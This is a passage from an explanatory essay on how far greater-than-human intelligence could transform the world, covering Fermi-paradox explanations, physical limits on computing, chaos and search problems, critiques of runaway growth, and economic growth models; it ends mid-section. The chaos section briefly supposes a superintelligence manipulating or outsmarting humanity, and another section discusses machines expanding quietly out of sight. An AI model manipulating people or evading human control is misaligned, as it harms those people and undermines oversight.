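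The argument is weaker if small stars are bad places for life, which they may be because many produce violent flares. Hanson and colleagues accept that humans are not surprisingly early if there are fewer than two hard steps and planets stay habitable for only a short time. The model is most useful for showing that minds could be remaking whole galaxies without our seeing any sign of them, if the nearest ones are far away or began only recently.

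### Staying small, hiding or dying out

In the remaining explanations, advanced civilisations have existed within range, but we cannot see them. These explanations have very different implications for what greater minds could do.

Greater minds might stay small because they are content with what they have, or because better technology lets them do more with less energy. Hanson doubts this would last. He argues that even a society absorbed in virtual reality would want more matter and energy to run better computers, and that any group that expanded would come to outnumber the rest. If greater minds nonetheless chose to stay small, a large transformation would be less likely, but this wouldn't show that one is impossible. Some small civilisations might also have transformed their own planets completely.

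Armstrong and Sandberg argue that hiding would be easy, because a civilisation could enclose a single star and use its energy to send slow probes to all the others while attracting little attention. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) makes a similar argument about machines that spread quietly, and recommends searching for faint traces and for objects left in our own solar system, including on the Moon. A hidden expansion would still be an enormous transformation, so this explanation does not count against the possibility of one, but its weakness is that it fits almost any observation.

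Civilisations might instead destroy themselves, which would hardly show that they lacked power. But this would explain the silence only if nearly every civilisation destroyed itself before launching any probes. Armstrong and Sandberg think the interval between acquiring dangerous technology and launching probes could be as short as a few decades. The destruction must also leave nothing behind that can spread, such as machines that kill their makers and then expand in their place.

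Physical limits explain the silence better than any shared choice or habit, because they would apply to every civilisation. They would also count most directly against a large transformation. Hanson lists two possible limits. If only travel between stars is impractical, greater-than-human intelligence could still remake its own planetary system. If very large engineering projects such as Dyson swarms are impossible, it could transform much less. Neither limit has a known basis in physics, although nobody has tested the machines that would have to exceed it.

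A shortage of resources could have a similar effect. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) proposes that no civilisation has filled the galaxy because none can keep growing exponentially. That would count against expansion over millions of years, but not necessarily against a short burst of growth. If a civilisation's energy use grew by 30% a year, it would increase a billionfold in about 80 years. The civilisation could then stop growing for good, and neither G-HAT nor Project Hephaistos would have detected it.

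## How far thinking can be extended, and what extra thinking cannot do

The absence of visible alien civilizations does not settle how much a greater mind could do, so any limits have to come from physics and mathematics. Matter could almost certainly be arranged to do far more thinking than human brains do. How much the world would change as a result is much less certain, because extra thinking makes only slow progress on some problems and none on others.

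### Thinking speed

A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while a fast neuron fires about a hundred times. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Soares use this difference to estimate how fast a mind could run. They suppose that doing the work of one neural firing takes 1,000 transistor operations in sequence. A transistor that switches a billion times a second could complete a million such sequences in that second, 10,000 times as many as the neuron's firings. A mind running at that speed could do a year of human thinking in less than an hour.

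Yudkowsky and Soares chose 1,000 operations to be generous. In the simplest electronic brain they can imagine, each neuron is either firing or silent, and fixed wiring determines what happens next. Such a brain would run at full transistor speed, but it could not learn, and it would ignore differences in the strength and timing of real nerve signals. The 1,000 operations allow for those differences, but not for the processes that determine whether a neuron fires at all. Nobody knows how many operations in a row a computer would need for those processes, though Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if it were well over 1,000. If it were 10,000, the machine would think about 900 times faster than a person instead of 10,000 times.

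The estimate also covers only a single chain of events, whereas a brain has about 86 billion neurons working at once. A machine would need enough circuits to run them all in parallel, or it would have to process them in turn and lose much of its speed. The figure is therefore a reasonable guess at what physics allows, but a poor guide to what anyone could afford to build. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, assumes only 10 to 100 times human speed in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on what machines broadly like today's language models could achieve.

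Distance is less of an obstacle. Signals travel at about 100 metres a second along the fastest nerves and about 200 million metres a second along optical fibre. A machine that thought 10,000 times as fast as a brain could therefore be 200 times as wide, about 30 metres across, without spending a larger share of each thought waiting for signals to cross it.

### Room for more computing

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that erasing information must release heat. The least energy needed to erase one bit, a single 0 or 1, is

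E = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, to estimate how much more energy-efficient chips could become. A basic operation on 8-bit numbers turns two of them into one, so it erases at least 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which makes the limit about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Present chips perform about 10¹³, so their efficiency could improve by a factor of about 3 million.

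That allowance for intermediate steps is small. An ordinary circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers has a few hundred logic gates, and if each gate erased a bit, chips could become only about 100,000 times more energy-efficient. But Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards, could in principle use less energy, though nobody has built a practical one. With present manufacturing methods, the research group Epoch AI estimates that chips could become only about 200 times more efficient.

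Forethought adds up the possible gains in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better software. For example, a program that does the same job with half the computing power doubles effective compute. The table gives the gains in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

| Source of the gain | Orders of magnitude | How Forethought reached the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 12 (range 9 to 15) | Comparison with human learning |
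| Better chips | 6 | Landauer's limit |
| More chips, with energy captured on Earth | 5 | 100 times AI's share of electricity, and 3,000 times the energy supply |
| More chips, with the Sun's whole output | 14 | A further billion times the energy |

The total is 23 orders of magnitude with energy captured on Earth and 32 with the whole Sun. Whether anyone could build, power and cool so many chips is a question about materials and energy. After that, growth would slow greatly. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that a civilisation expanding beyond its own star can increase its resources no faster than the cube of time, because it cannot travel faster than light.

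The software figure is the least certain of these. Forethought starts from an estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations, based on a brain performing 10¹⁵ operations a second for about 30 years. It then guesses that OpenAI would use 10²⁹ operations to train GPT-6, which did not yet exist, by assuming that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If the machine's operations were as useful as the brain's, the machine would need 100,000 times as many as a person to learn, which leaves room to improve its learning efficiency by five orders of magnitude.

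Another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude come from the argument that the brain is far from the best possible learner. People spend little of their lives in concentrated study, much of their learning material is poor, and evolution had to build their brains within biological limits. Adding these orders to the earlier estimate gives the range of 9 to 15.

The top of that range is a million times the bottom. Published estimates of the brain's computing rate also differ by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has measured how much more efficiently a program could learn than a brain does. Forethought calls its work a rough research note, and its conclusion that software has a lot of room to improve is more reliable than the number 12, because programmers have already made very large gains. According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), the computing needed to match a leading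 image-recognition program of 2012 has since fallen by about two-thirds every year. At that rate, it falls by nearly five orders of magnitude in ten years.

More effective compute does not mean proportionally more intelligence. One kind of program might reach its limit long before the hardware does, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that progress could stall even earlier because of shortcomings in the AI that starts it. Genewein and colleagues still think machines are unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least when many work together, because a machine's advantages in speed, memory and copying grow with computing power, while a brain's abilities do not. They also hold that a mind far above the human level would not be all-knowing or all-powerful.

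### Five things that limit a clever mind

Amodei explains that the value of extra intelligence depends on what else is in short supply, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. He lists five things that could hold back even a very clever mind.

Thinking faster does not speed up the outside world. Cells can take days to grow, animal experiments take months and human studies take years. Scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. A lack of data can also limit progress. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and Amodei suspects that a superintelligent physicist would do little better until someone built a bigger accelerator.

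Some systems, such as three stars pulling on one another by gravity, are too complex to predict far ahead. People set limits too, through laws, habits and fears, which Amodei thinks have kept nuclear power from achieving what it technically could. The laws of physics also prevent anyone from sending a signal faster than light or unstirring a pudding.

Most of these limits are likely to loosen over time. A biologist who must now wait for an animal experiment might invent a way to learn the same thing from cells in a dish. A clever mind could help design a bigger particle accelerator or persuade a government to simplify its rules for medical trials. Amodei therefore expects every limit except physical law to constrain intelligence heavily at first, then less as people and AI systems find ways around it.

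In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of the essay, one reader finds even this too cautious. Since machines could put many times more thought into each obstacle than our whole civilisation has given to any subject, the reader asks how anyone can be confident that no way round exists. This is a good reason not to treat today's delays as permanent, but it does not show that a way round exists in any particular case, or that it would be quick to build.

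### Fewer and better experiments

A greater mind could not make bacteria grow faster, but it might need to grow fewer cultures. Suppose a biologist has 1,000 equally likely explanations for a disease, and exactly one is right. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 experiments on average. If each experiment instead rules out half of the remaining explanations, ten experiments are enough.

No amount of intelligence could reliably pick out the correct one of 1,000 explanations using nine experiments that each give only a yes or a no. Nine such experiments have only 512 possible sets of results. A better mind would have to know something in advance that made some explanations more likely, or find an experiment with more possible outcomes, such as one that measures thousands of genes at once.

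The computer model in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) has a similar limit, because intelligence in that model reduces wasted tests but not productive ones. If nine tests in ten are wasted, even perfect judgement makes research only ten times faster. However, the model leaves out two abilities that the paper counts as part of real intelligence and that the biologist uses to halve the list each time. These are learning about one idea from a test of another, and finding general rules that shrink the whole search.

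Simulation can replace some experiments. After the United States stopped exploding nuclear weapons in 1992, its laboratories used computer models and smaller experiments to check that the ageing weapons would still work. They could do this because their scientists understood the physics well and had results from more than 1,000 earlier tests. Biologists have no comparably reliable model of a human cell, let alone a human body.

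Amodei believes intelligence matters most for the few discoveries that the rest of biology depends on. By his estimate, about one new tool or insight a year, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR, accounts for more than half of progress in the field. He thinks many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. One reason is that the same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Another is that many could have been made years earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

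Some of that delay was due to missing data rather than a lack of cleverness. Researchers recognised in 2005 that CRISPR helps bacteria fight viruses, after finding that stretches of it matched the DNA of known viruses. To find the matches, they needed large collections of sequenced genomes, which did not exist in the 1980s. A greater mind might have suspected the answer much sooner, but it would still have had to sequence the right viruses to check.

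### Forecasts in a chaotic world

Extra thinking helps especially little in predicting chaotic systems, where tiny errors grow exponentially. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* gives the example of a pinball table, where uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the round disks. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown to the size of a disk, so nobody can predict where the ball will go next.

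If the starting error is e, and the forecast fails once the error reaches the size of a disk, D, then the number of bounces one can predict is

n = log(D ÷ e) ÷ log 5

Measuring the starting position ten times more accurately adds log 10 ÷ log 5, or about 1.4 bounces, however accurate the measurement already was.

| Error in the starting position | Bounces one can predict |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.4 |
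| 0.01 millimetres | 4.9 |
| 0.001 millimetres | 6.3 |
| The size of an atom (a ten-millionth of a millimetre) | 12 |

Improving the precision a millionfold, from a tenth of a millimetre to the width of an atom, makes the forecast less than four times as long. Going much further is impossible, because quantum physics limits how precisely anyone can know both where a ball is and how fast it is moving.

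Weather behaves similarly. As AI Impacts explains in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, after about ten days detailed simulations do worse than a guess based on past weather at the same place and time of year. Short-range forecasts have improved at a roughly steady pace, even though forecasters have used exponentially more computing. Averages are easier to predict, but in some chaotic systems they shift unpredictably too.

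Human brains may be partly chaotic too. Single neurons can behave chaotically, although researchers do not know whether the effect spreads through the whole brain. AI Impacts suggests that if it does, some human behaviour would be unpredictable to any mind, and a superintelligence would find people harder to manipulate. However, manipulation doesn't always require a precise forecast. Advertisers sell a great deal without being able to predict what any one customer will do on a given day.

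A mind can often avoid the need to predict. A commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* argued that control usually means staying out of chaotic situations, as good pinball players do. They trap the ball on a flipper, wait until it is still and take aim again, so they never need to foresee 12 bounces. People who live by a river can build a flood wall without knowing the date of the next flood. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what any mind can do, but denies that this would stop a superintelligence from outsmarting humanity.

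Chaos can even help a mind that can measure and correct as it goes, because small pushes have large effects. In the 1980s NASA engineers used the little fuel left in an old spacecraft to send it to a comet. They made small, carefully timed burns near the Earth and Moon, where the combined pull of the two bodies magnified each change of course. This was a case of the three-body problem, which Amodei describes as too complex to predict. The engineers did not have to predict the path years ahead, because they could check the spacecraft's position and adjust.

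### Searches that double with every variable

Other problems are hard because they have too many possible answers. The satisfiability problem, a standard problem in computer science, is to find out whether any combination of values for a list of yes-or-no variables meets every condition in a second list. Three variables have eight combinations, and each further variable doubles the number. Since 2²⁰ is about a million, a computer a million times as powerful can check every combination for only 20 more variables in the same time. The gains Forethought describes from better chips and from using the Sun's whole output, 20 orders of magnitude in all, would add 66 variables.

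Checking every combination is the crudest method, and a good mind would look for a better one. In 3-SAT, a version in which each condition involves at most three variables, the best methods known before October 2026 multiplied the time by about 1.31 for each extra variable instead of doubling it. With a million times more computing, those methods can handle about 50 more variables, compared with 20 for checking every combination.

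For about 25 years, many computer scientists assumed that no method could escape this kind of growth. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that the time needed for 3-SAT must multiply by some fixed factor with each added variable. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic disproved this "exponential time hypothesis" by finding methods in which the factor shrinks towards 1, though very slowly, as the problem grows. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that an older, weaker hypothesis could still be true, and that if it is, many results based on the disproved one would survive with only slight changes.

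The new methods are useless in practice, because the older ones are still faster on any problem that someone could write down. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) calculates how large a problem must be before Anthropic's method beats the best older ones. Even with Majdoddin's improvements, and for formulas with only as many conditions as variables, the problem would need about 10¹²⁶ conditions. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

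The disproof is still a reason not to confuse the limits of known methods with the limits of thought. In an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), the computer scientist Ryan Williams said that he had publicly doubted the hypothesis before it was disproved and felt vindicated. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method for such problems exists, but nobody has proved this, so a greater mind might find one.

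Most practical problems do not need a perfect answer. Finding the shortest route through a large number of cities is another search that grows extremely fast with size, yet programs have found a tour of 1.9 million places around the world that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible. The difficulty of finding the best route therefore need not stop a machine from planning deliveries very well. But a greater mind could improve this tour very little, since even a perfect route would save less than one kilometre in 2,000. Code-breaking does require an exact answer, because a key that is nearly right will not decrypt the message.

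### Thorstad's doubts about runaway growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving machines would become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they were far beyond humans. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that there are good reasons to expect growth to slow down, though he doesn't hold that such rapid growth is physically impossible.

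One reason is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. Between 1971 and 2014, chip makers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but the research needed for each doubling grew 18-fold. He argues that machines would face the same difficulty, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

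Bottlenecks would slow progress further. If a computer can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but not the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Some economists expect weak links to limit whole economies in this way. Thorstad adds that better hardware needs mines, factories and power stations, and that the parts of the best transistors are already only about ten atoms wide.

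His last reason is that performance has grown much more slowly than computing power. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power had produced only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and oil exploration. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

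How damaging this is depends on the scale used to measure performance. In chess, a lead of 400 rating points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 means about a hundred to one, so a player whose rating rises in a straight line improves its odds exponentially. In weather forecasting, straight-line improvement is a disappointment, because people want more days of warning and each extra day takes more computing than the one before.

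The history of chips also looks less discouraging if one compares the gains with the extra research they required. The research needed for each doubling grew 18-fold, while the number of transistors on a chip grew more than a millionfold. If the chips themselves had been doing the research, their extra computing power could have outweighed the extra difficulty many times over. But research would have had to speed up in proportion to computing power, and Thorstad's bottlenecks would prevent that if chip designers had to wait for factories to make and test each design.

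Thorstad is more convincing when he criticises the evidence on the other side. Chalmers argues that more intelligent designers produce proportionally more intelligent machines. He notes that Alan Turing could design a computer while an average person could design nothing important, though the difference in intelligence between them was fairly small. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the very start of computing, when the easiest discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer, so intelligence is not the same as the ability to design intelligent machines. Bostrom suggests that a machine could improve quickly by absorbing the Library of Congress. Thorstad accepts this but sees no reason to expect a long series of such gains, and the gain from first reading the library cannot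 be repeated.

His argument is compatible with minds well beyond ours. He concedes that diminishing returns may not greatly hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or jump beyond current knowledge". If he is right, minds greater than ours might take decades to improve much further, but they could transform the world in the meantime with the abilities they already had.

### Chollet's nearly round ball

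In 2017 Chollet argued that the environment, rather than the brain, limits what people achieve. He made a different claim in March 2026, in posts that the economist Noah Smith quotes on his blog Noahpinion. Chollet describes intelligence as a conversion ratio, roughly how efficiently a mind turns experience into understanding, and such a ratio has a best possible value. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, since polishing a nearly round ball makes little difference. He thinks clever people are close to the limit, though not quite at it. Machines will have more speed and memory, but he says people can mostly get these from tools.

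Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI, a mathematical model of the best possible learner. This imaginary agent scores as high as possible on average across every task a computer could generate. No real computer can run it, because the calculation would never finish. AIXI supports Chollet's belief in a limit but gives no way to measure how close people are to that limit.

On some tasks, people are probably already close to the best possible performance. Smith quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who predict that AI will not forecast elections meaningfully better than trained people, because so much depends on chance. If all the available evidence gives one candidate a 70% chance, no forecaster using that evidence can call such elections correctly more than 70% of the time. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) extends this argument to most real-world problems,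 arguing that reliable information is limited and extra reasoning cannot replace it. But the argument assumes that the evidence stays the same, and a mind that could interview every voter would have more evidence.

The differences between people count against Chollet's claim. Human brains share one design and differ little in size, yet a few children can do mathematics at 12 that most adults never master. If ordinary brains were nearly as good as any mind could be, the best should be only slightly better than the rest. Forethought also treats these differences as a sign that learning could become much more efficient. The evidence is only suggestive, because a slightly better learner might solve a hard problem that defeats everyone else, and talented people also tend to practise more.

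Forethought estimates that programs could learn 4 to 10 orders of magnitude more efficiently than a brain. Most of that estimate is about how much computing a mind needs, while Chollet's ratio is about how much experience it needs, so the two conflict less directly than they seem to. A program could need as much experience as a person but process it with far less computing, which would make it cheap to run in enormous numbers.

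Alex Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, objects that no learner is best at every kind of problem. Human brains may be nearly ideal for the problems our ancestors faced, such as keeping track of a few companions, and poor at others. People can hold only about seven things in mind at once. Writing 500 variables in a notebook does not help them see a pattern that involves all 500 together, such as how a protein folds. Chollet could answer that a person can give the variables to a computer program, but then the program finds the pattern, and a person who cannot grasp it has to take the result on trust.

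Smith thinks that Chollet may be right about individual minds, but he still expects machines to bring large gains. People can build more machines whenever they can afford to, and machines might learn skills that nobody can write down. Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that, if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. No single employee knows how to make them, because the knowledge consists of many small tricks spread among the staff. Smith suggests that a machine with sensors throughout a factory could collect such tricks and test small changes to them much faster than people do, without having to be cleverer than the workers. Each test would still take as long as the process itself.

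## Economic models of growth when machines do the thinking

Experiments, factories and human decisions can delay a mind that thinks quickly. Economists can use growth models to estimate how much these delays would affect a whole economy. The models share most of their components, but because they differ in a few assumptions, some give growth below 3% a year for decades and others give more than 30%.

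### Why standard theory allows explosive growth

New ideas raise output, higher output pays for more research, and research produces more ideas. This loop does not cause explosive growth today because production and research both need people, and people no longer have more children when they grow richer. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) argues that machines able to do human work would remove this limit, because a society could build more workers just as it now builds more lorries. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of such models, describes this as letting capital "self-replicate" and finds that it typically speeds up growth.

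Erdil and Besiroglu use a standard equation for the production of ideas:

g = k × I^λ ÷ A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, meaning how much an economy produces from given inputs, and g is the growth rate of A. I is the amount spent on research, and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much it helps to do more research at the same time, and φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

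Long-run growth depends on the ratio λ/φ. Nicholas Bloom, Chad Jones and two colleagues estimated in 2020 that it was about 0.32 for the American economy. At that value, once technology has doubled, keeping it improving at the same rate takes nearly nine times as much research.

Even so, growth can keep accelerating if machines do all the work. Suppose a country doubles both its research spending and its stock of machines and buildings. Doubling research eventually makes technology about 25% better. Machines and buildings account for only about 35% of the cost of production today, so doubling them with the same number of workers raises output by about 27%. Together, these gains raise output to about 1.6 times its original level. Because output has less than doubled, the next doubling is harder to afford. If machines can do all the work, doubling them doubles output, and better technology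 brings the total to about 2.5 times the original level. The next doubling is then easier to afford, and growth speeds up.

The general condition for accelerating growth is

β + λ/φ > 1

where β measures how strongly output responds to the inputs that people can build. With λ/φ at 0.32, β only has to exceed 0.68. The loop could therefore survive some shortages. If land were scarce, for example, and doubling every machine raised output by only 61%, growth would still accelerate.

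Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to several sectors whose discoveries help one another. In their model, automating research offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas and increases how much each sector's discoveries help the others. The effects on growth may be slow at first and then compound rapidly.

Erdil and Besiroglu also show that growth could exceed 30% without any new ideas, if machine workers are cheap enough. They assume that matching a human worker takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 best guess for the human brain. Hardware that fast would cost about $15,000 at the prices of the time. Growth would then pass 30% if the economy invested at least 20% of its income, as Western countries often have. If the machine needed ten times as much computing, it would cost $150,000, and the economy would have to invest all its income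 to grow that fast. Estimates of the brain's computing rate vary by more than a factor of ten. The price also covers only computing and electricity, and leaves out the body a machine would need for physical work such as plumbing. But the calculation also assumes that hardware never gets cheaper, although its price has fallen for decades.

The remaining argument requires only a single large jump in output. If full automation made the economy ten times as large over eight years, growth would average 33% a year during that period, even if it then stopped.

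Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, and a preference for goods made by people. They find none decisive and criticize many for not being quantified. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but warn against confidence in that figure because it relies on applying the models far outside the conditions in which they have been tested.

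### Weak links

One objection is that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but, as Jones points out, nobody is 100 million times as productive. A computer can solve a huge set of equations almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which equations to solve and which hypothesis to test.

These decisions are weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains why the weak-link idea is also called the O-ring theory. In 1986, cold weather stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed joints in the space shuttle Challenger, and the shuttle exploded. The accident partly inspired Michael Kremer to develop a model in which the least reliable part of a process limits the whole.

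How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, s. This is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when the ratio of their prices changes by 1%. If s is zero, firms must use the inputs in fixed proportions, like car bodies and wheels. If s is below one, every input is essential, and an endless supply of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. If s is above one, firms can largely replace one input with the other.

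Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build this into a production function, a formula that gives total output Y from the amounts of each task that the economy completes:

Y = (a₁ × Y₁^r + a₂ × Y₂^r + …)^(1/r), where r = (s − 1) ÷ s

Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task, and a₁ and a₂ are the tasks' weights. When s is below one, r is negative, so a task's term in the brackets shrinks as the economy does more of that task. In a competitive market, each term's share of the bracketed sum equals that task's share of total costs.

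Suppose that tasks with a cost share of c become free and unlimited, while every other input stays the same. Their terms shrink to zero, which leaves 1 − c of the original sum. Raising this to the power 1/r gives the gain:

output is multiplied by (1 − c)^(s ÷ (s − 1))

At s = 0.5, this works like a journey in several stages. If one stage takes half the total time, speeding it up can at most halve the length of the journey, even if that stage becomes instant.

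| Share of costs that becomes free | s = 0.2 | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +0.5% | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| 33% | +11% | +19% | +50% | 3.4 times |
| 50% | +19% | +35% | double | 8 times |
| 90% | +78% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 3.2 times | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1 million times |

Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, so free and unlimited software would make the country roughly 2% richer if the elasticity s is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti estimate that mental work people can do at a computer makes up a third of the economy. At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, making all of it free adds less than 20% to output. In Jones's published essay, according to Conversable Economist, replacing half of all inputs adds 19%, which matches the formula at s = 0.2.

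At s = 0.5, eliminating the first 50% of costs doubles output, and so does raising the share eliminated from 98% to 99%. An economy could therefore automate most of its work with modest gains and then grow enormously as it automated the rest.

The formula understates the gain in one respect, because it excludes any work done by people after machines replace them. Suppose mental labour, physical labour and capital each make up a third of costs. If the people who lost mental jobs took physical ones and did them equally well, output at s = 0.3 would rise by about 48% instead of 19%.

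The results depend heavily on s, which nobody has measured directly for tasks. Most studies estimate how easily machines replace workers in general and find values between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower, because these estimates also include the effect of firms handing new tasks to machines.

They also cite the share of income that goes to the owners of computers in American business. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computers are now much more widely used. One would expect the share to fall if s is below one, but the fall is surprisingly small. At s = 0.5, a thousandfold increase in computing relative to total output should have cut the share a thousandfold if computers had kept doing the same tasks. Either computers kept taking over new tasks, as they do in Jones and Tonetti's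 model, or s is closer to one than the model assumes.

### A slow acceleration

Jones and Tonetti combine weak links and the idea loop in one model. In their model, research uses the same goods as everything else, so automating production also automates research. Their equation for ideas implies a λ/φ of one-third, almost the same as Erdil and Besiroglu's.

The model's speed of automation is based on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks machines did in each decade. ChatGPT listed essential tasks in each industry and estimated when machines took them over. By this count, machines did 33% of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. The model implies that machines improve at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improve at theirs. If automation had stopped in 1950 but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, 87% of later productivity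 growth would not have happened.

The economists call this measurement heroic, and their result depends heavily on it. If automation had gone half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

In the March 2026 version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075 if automation continues as it has in private business. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be without the acceleration. In an earlier version, they estimated the gain in output by 2060 at 19%.

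If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. A newer run in Jones's slides from May 2026 reaches 13% by 2040. This case is more of a thought experiment than a forecast. In the March version, it starts with growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice the usual American rate.

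In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth accelerates without limit if Φ, the strength of the feedback loop, is above one. Φ is 2.06 in the computer case and 0.95 if past trends continue. Even at 0.95, growth would eventually approach 19% a year, but only after a very long time.

Long-run growth also depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually settles at about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve at those tasks. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. If automation continues at its past pace, the two cases look the same for the next 75 years, so an economist could not tell from decades of steady growth which one was coming.

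### Why models with weak links disagree

Epoch AI's *GATE* model (2025) also has weak links, but it produces much more dramatic results. It connects investment in computing and better algorithms to the share of tasks that AI can do, and then to total economic output. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires automating about 50% to 70% of tasks.

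They then added three obstacles: AI companies capture only part of the value they create, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and workers cannot move to new tasks. Even with all three, when AI has automated 40% of tasks, growth reaches 12%, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak. Growth becomes explosive around full automation.

Some of the model's results are plainly wrong. Its standard settings give growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The same settings imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, nearly a quarter of its output and fifty times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate project. Potlogea and Ho suspect that the world is investing too little, but cannot fully explain the difference. Since this investment drives much of the growth in the model, the error casts doubt on how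 soon that growth would come, but matters less for what an economy could do once the machines existed.

*GATE* differs from Jones and Tonetti partly because it assumes a higher elasticity. Its standard setting is equivalent to an s of about 0.6, compared with their 0.3. If inputs that make up 30% of costs became free, output would rise by 71% at s = 0.6 but by only 17% at s = 0.3.

Speed matters even more, because the growth rate depends on how many years the gain takes. The table shows the same gains spread over three years and over thirty.

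| Extra growth a year while 30% of costs become free | Over 3 years | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0.6 | 20% | 1.8% |
| s = 0.3 | 5% | 0.5% |

Jones and Tonetti's slower case falls near the bottom right of this table. In it, machines initially take over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, a pace that would automate half of them in about 40 years. *GATE* is nearer the top left, with large accelerations in its first five years.

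The models also differ in what happens to the other inputs. In *GATE*'s standard version, workers move to the tasks machines cannot yet do, easing the shortage there, and huge investment keeps adding machine workers. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the economy invests a steady 20% of its output, and machines take over a task only when progress has made them cheaper than people.

Different assumptions about how hard ideas are to find explain very little of why the models' results differ. Jones and Tonetti make nearly the same assumption as Erdil and Besiroglu, and *GATE* produces explosive growth just by adding workers, without modeling general technological progress.

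The models differ mainly in how quickly machines learn to do what people do. Jones and Tonetti's slower case extrapolates from past machines, each of which could do only a few things, so it is a sensible guide if AI turns out to be another such machine. But it has machines taking decades to learn the remaining human tasks. It is therefore weak evidence about what would happen once greater-than-human minds existed, when machines could quickly take over every mental task. The outcome would then depend on physical work and on everything else that thought cannot supply.

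### Intelligence saturation

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into a physical sector and an intelligence sector, which covers any work that people can do remotely. Surgery and classroom teaching require a lot of thought but count as physical because somebody has to be there. Intelligence helps people use hands, tools and machines well, but it cannot replace them. For instance, better lesson plans help a school, but pupils still need teachers and classrooms.

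The two sectors combine in the same kind of formula as before:

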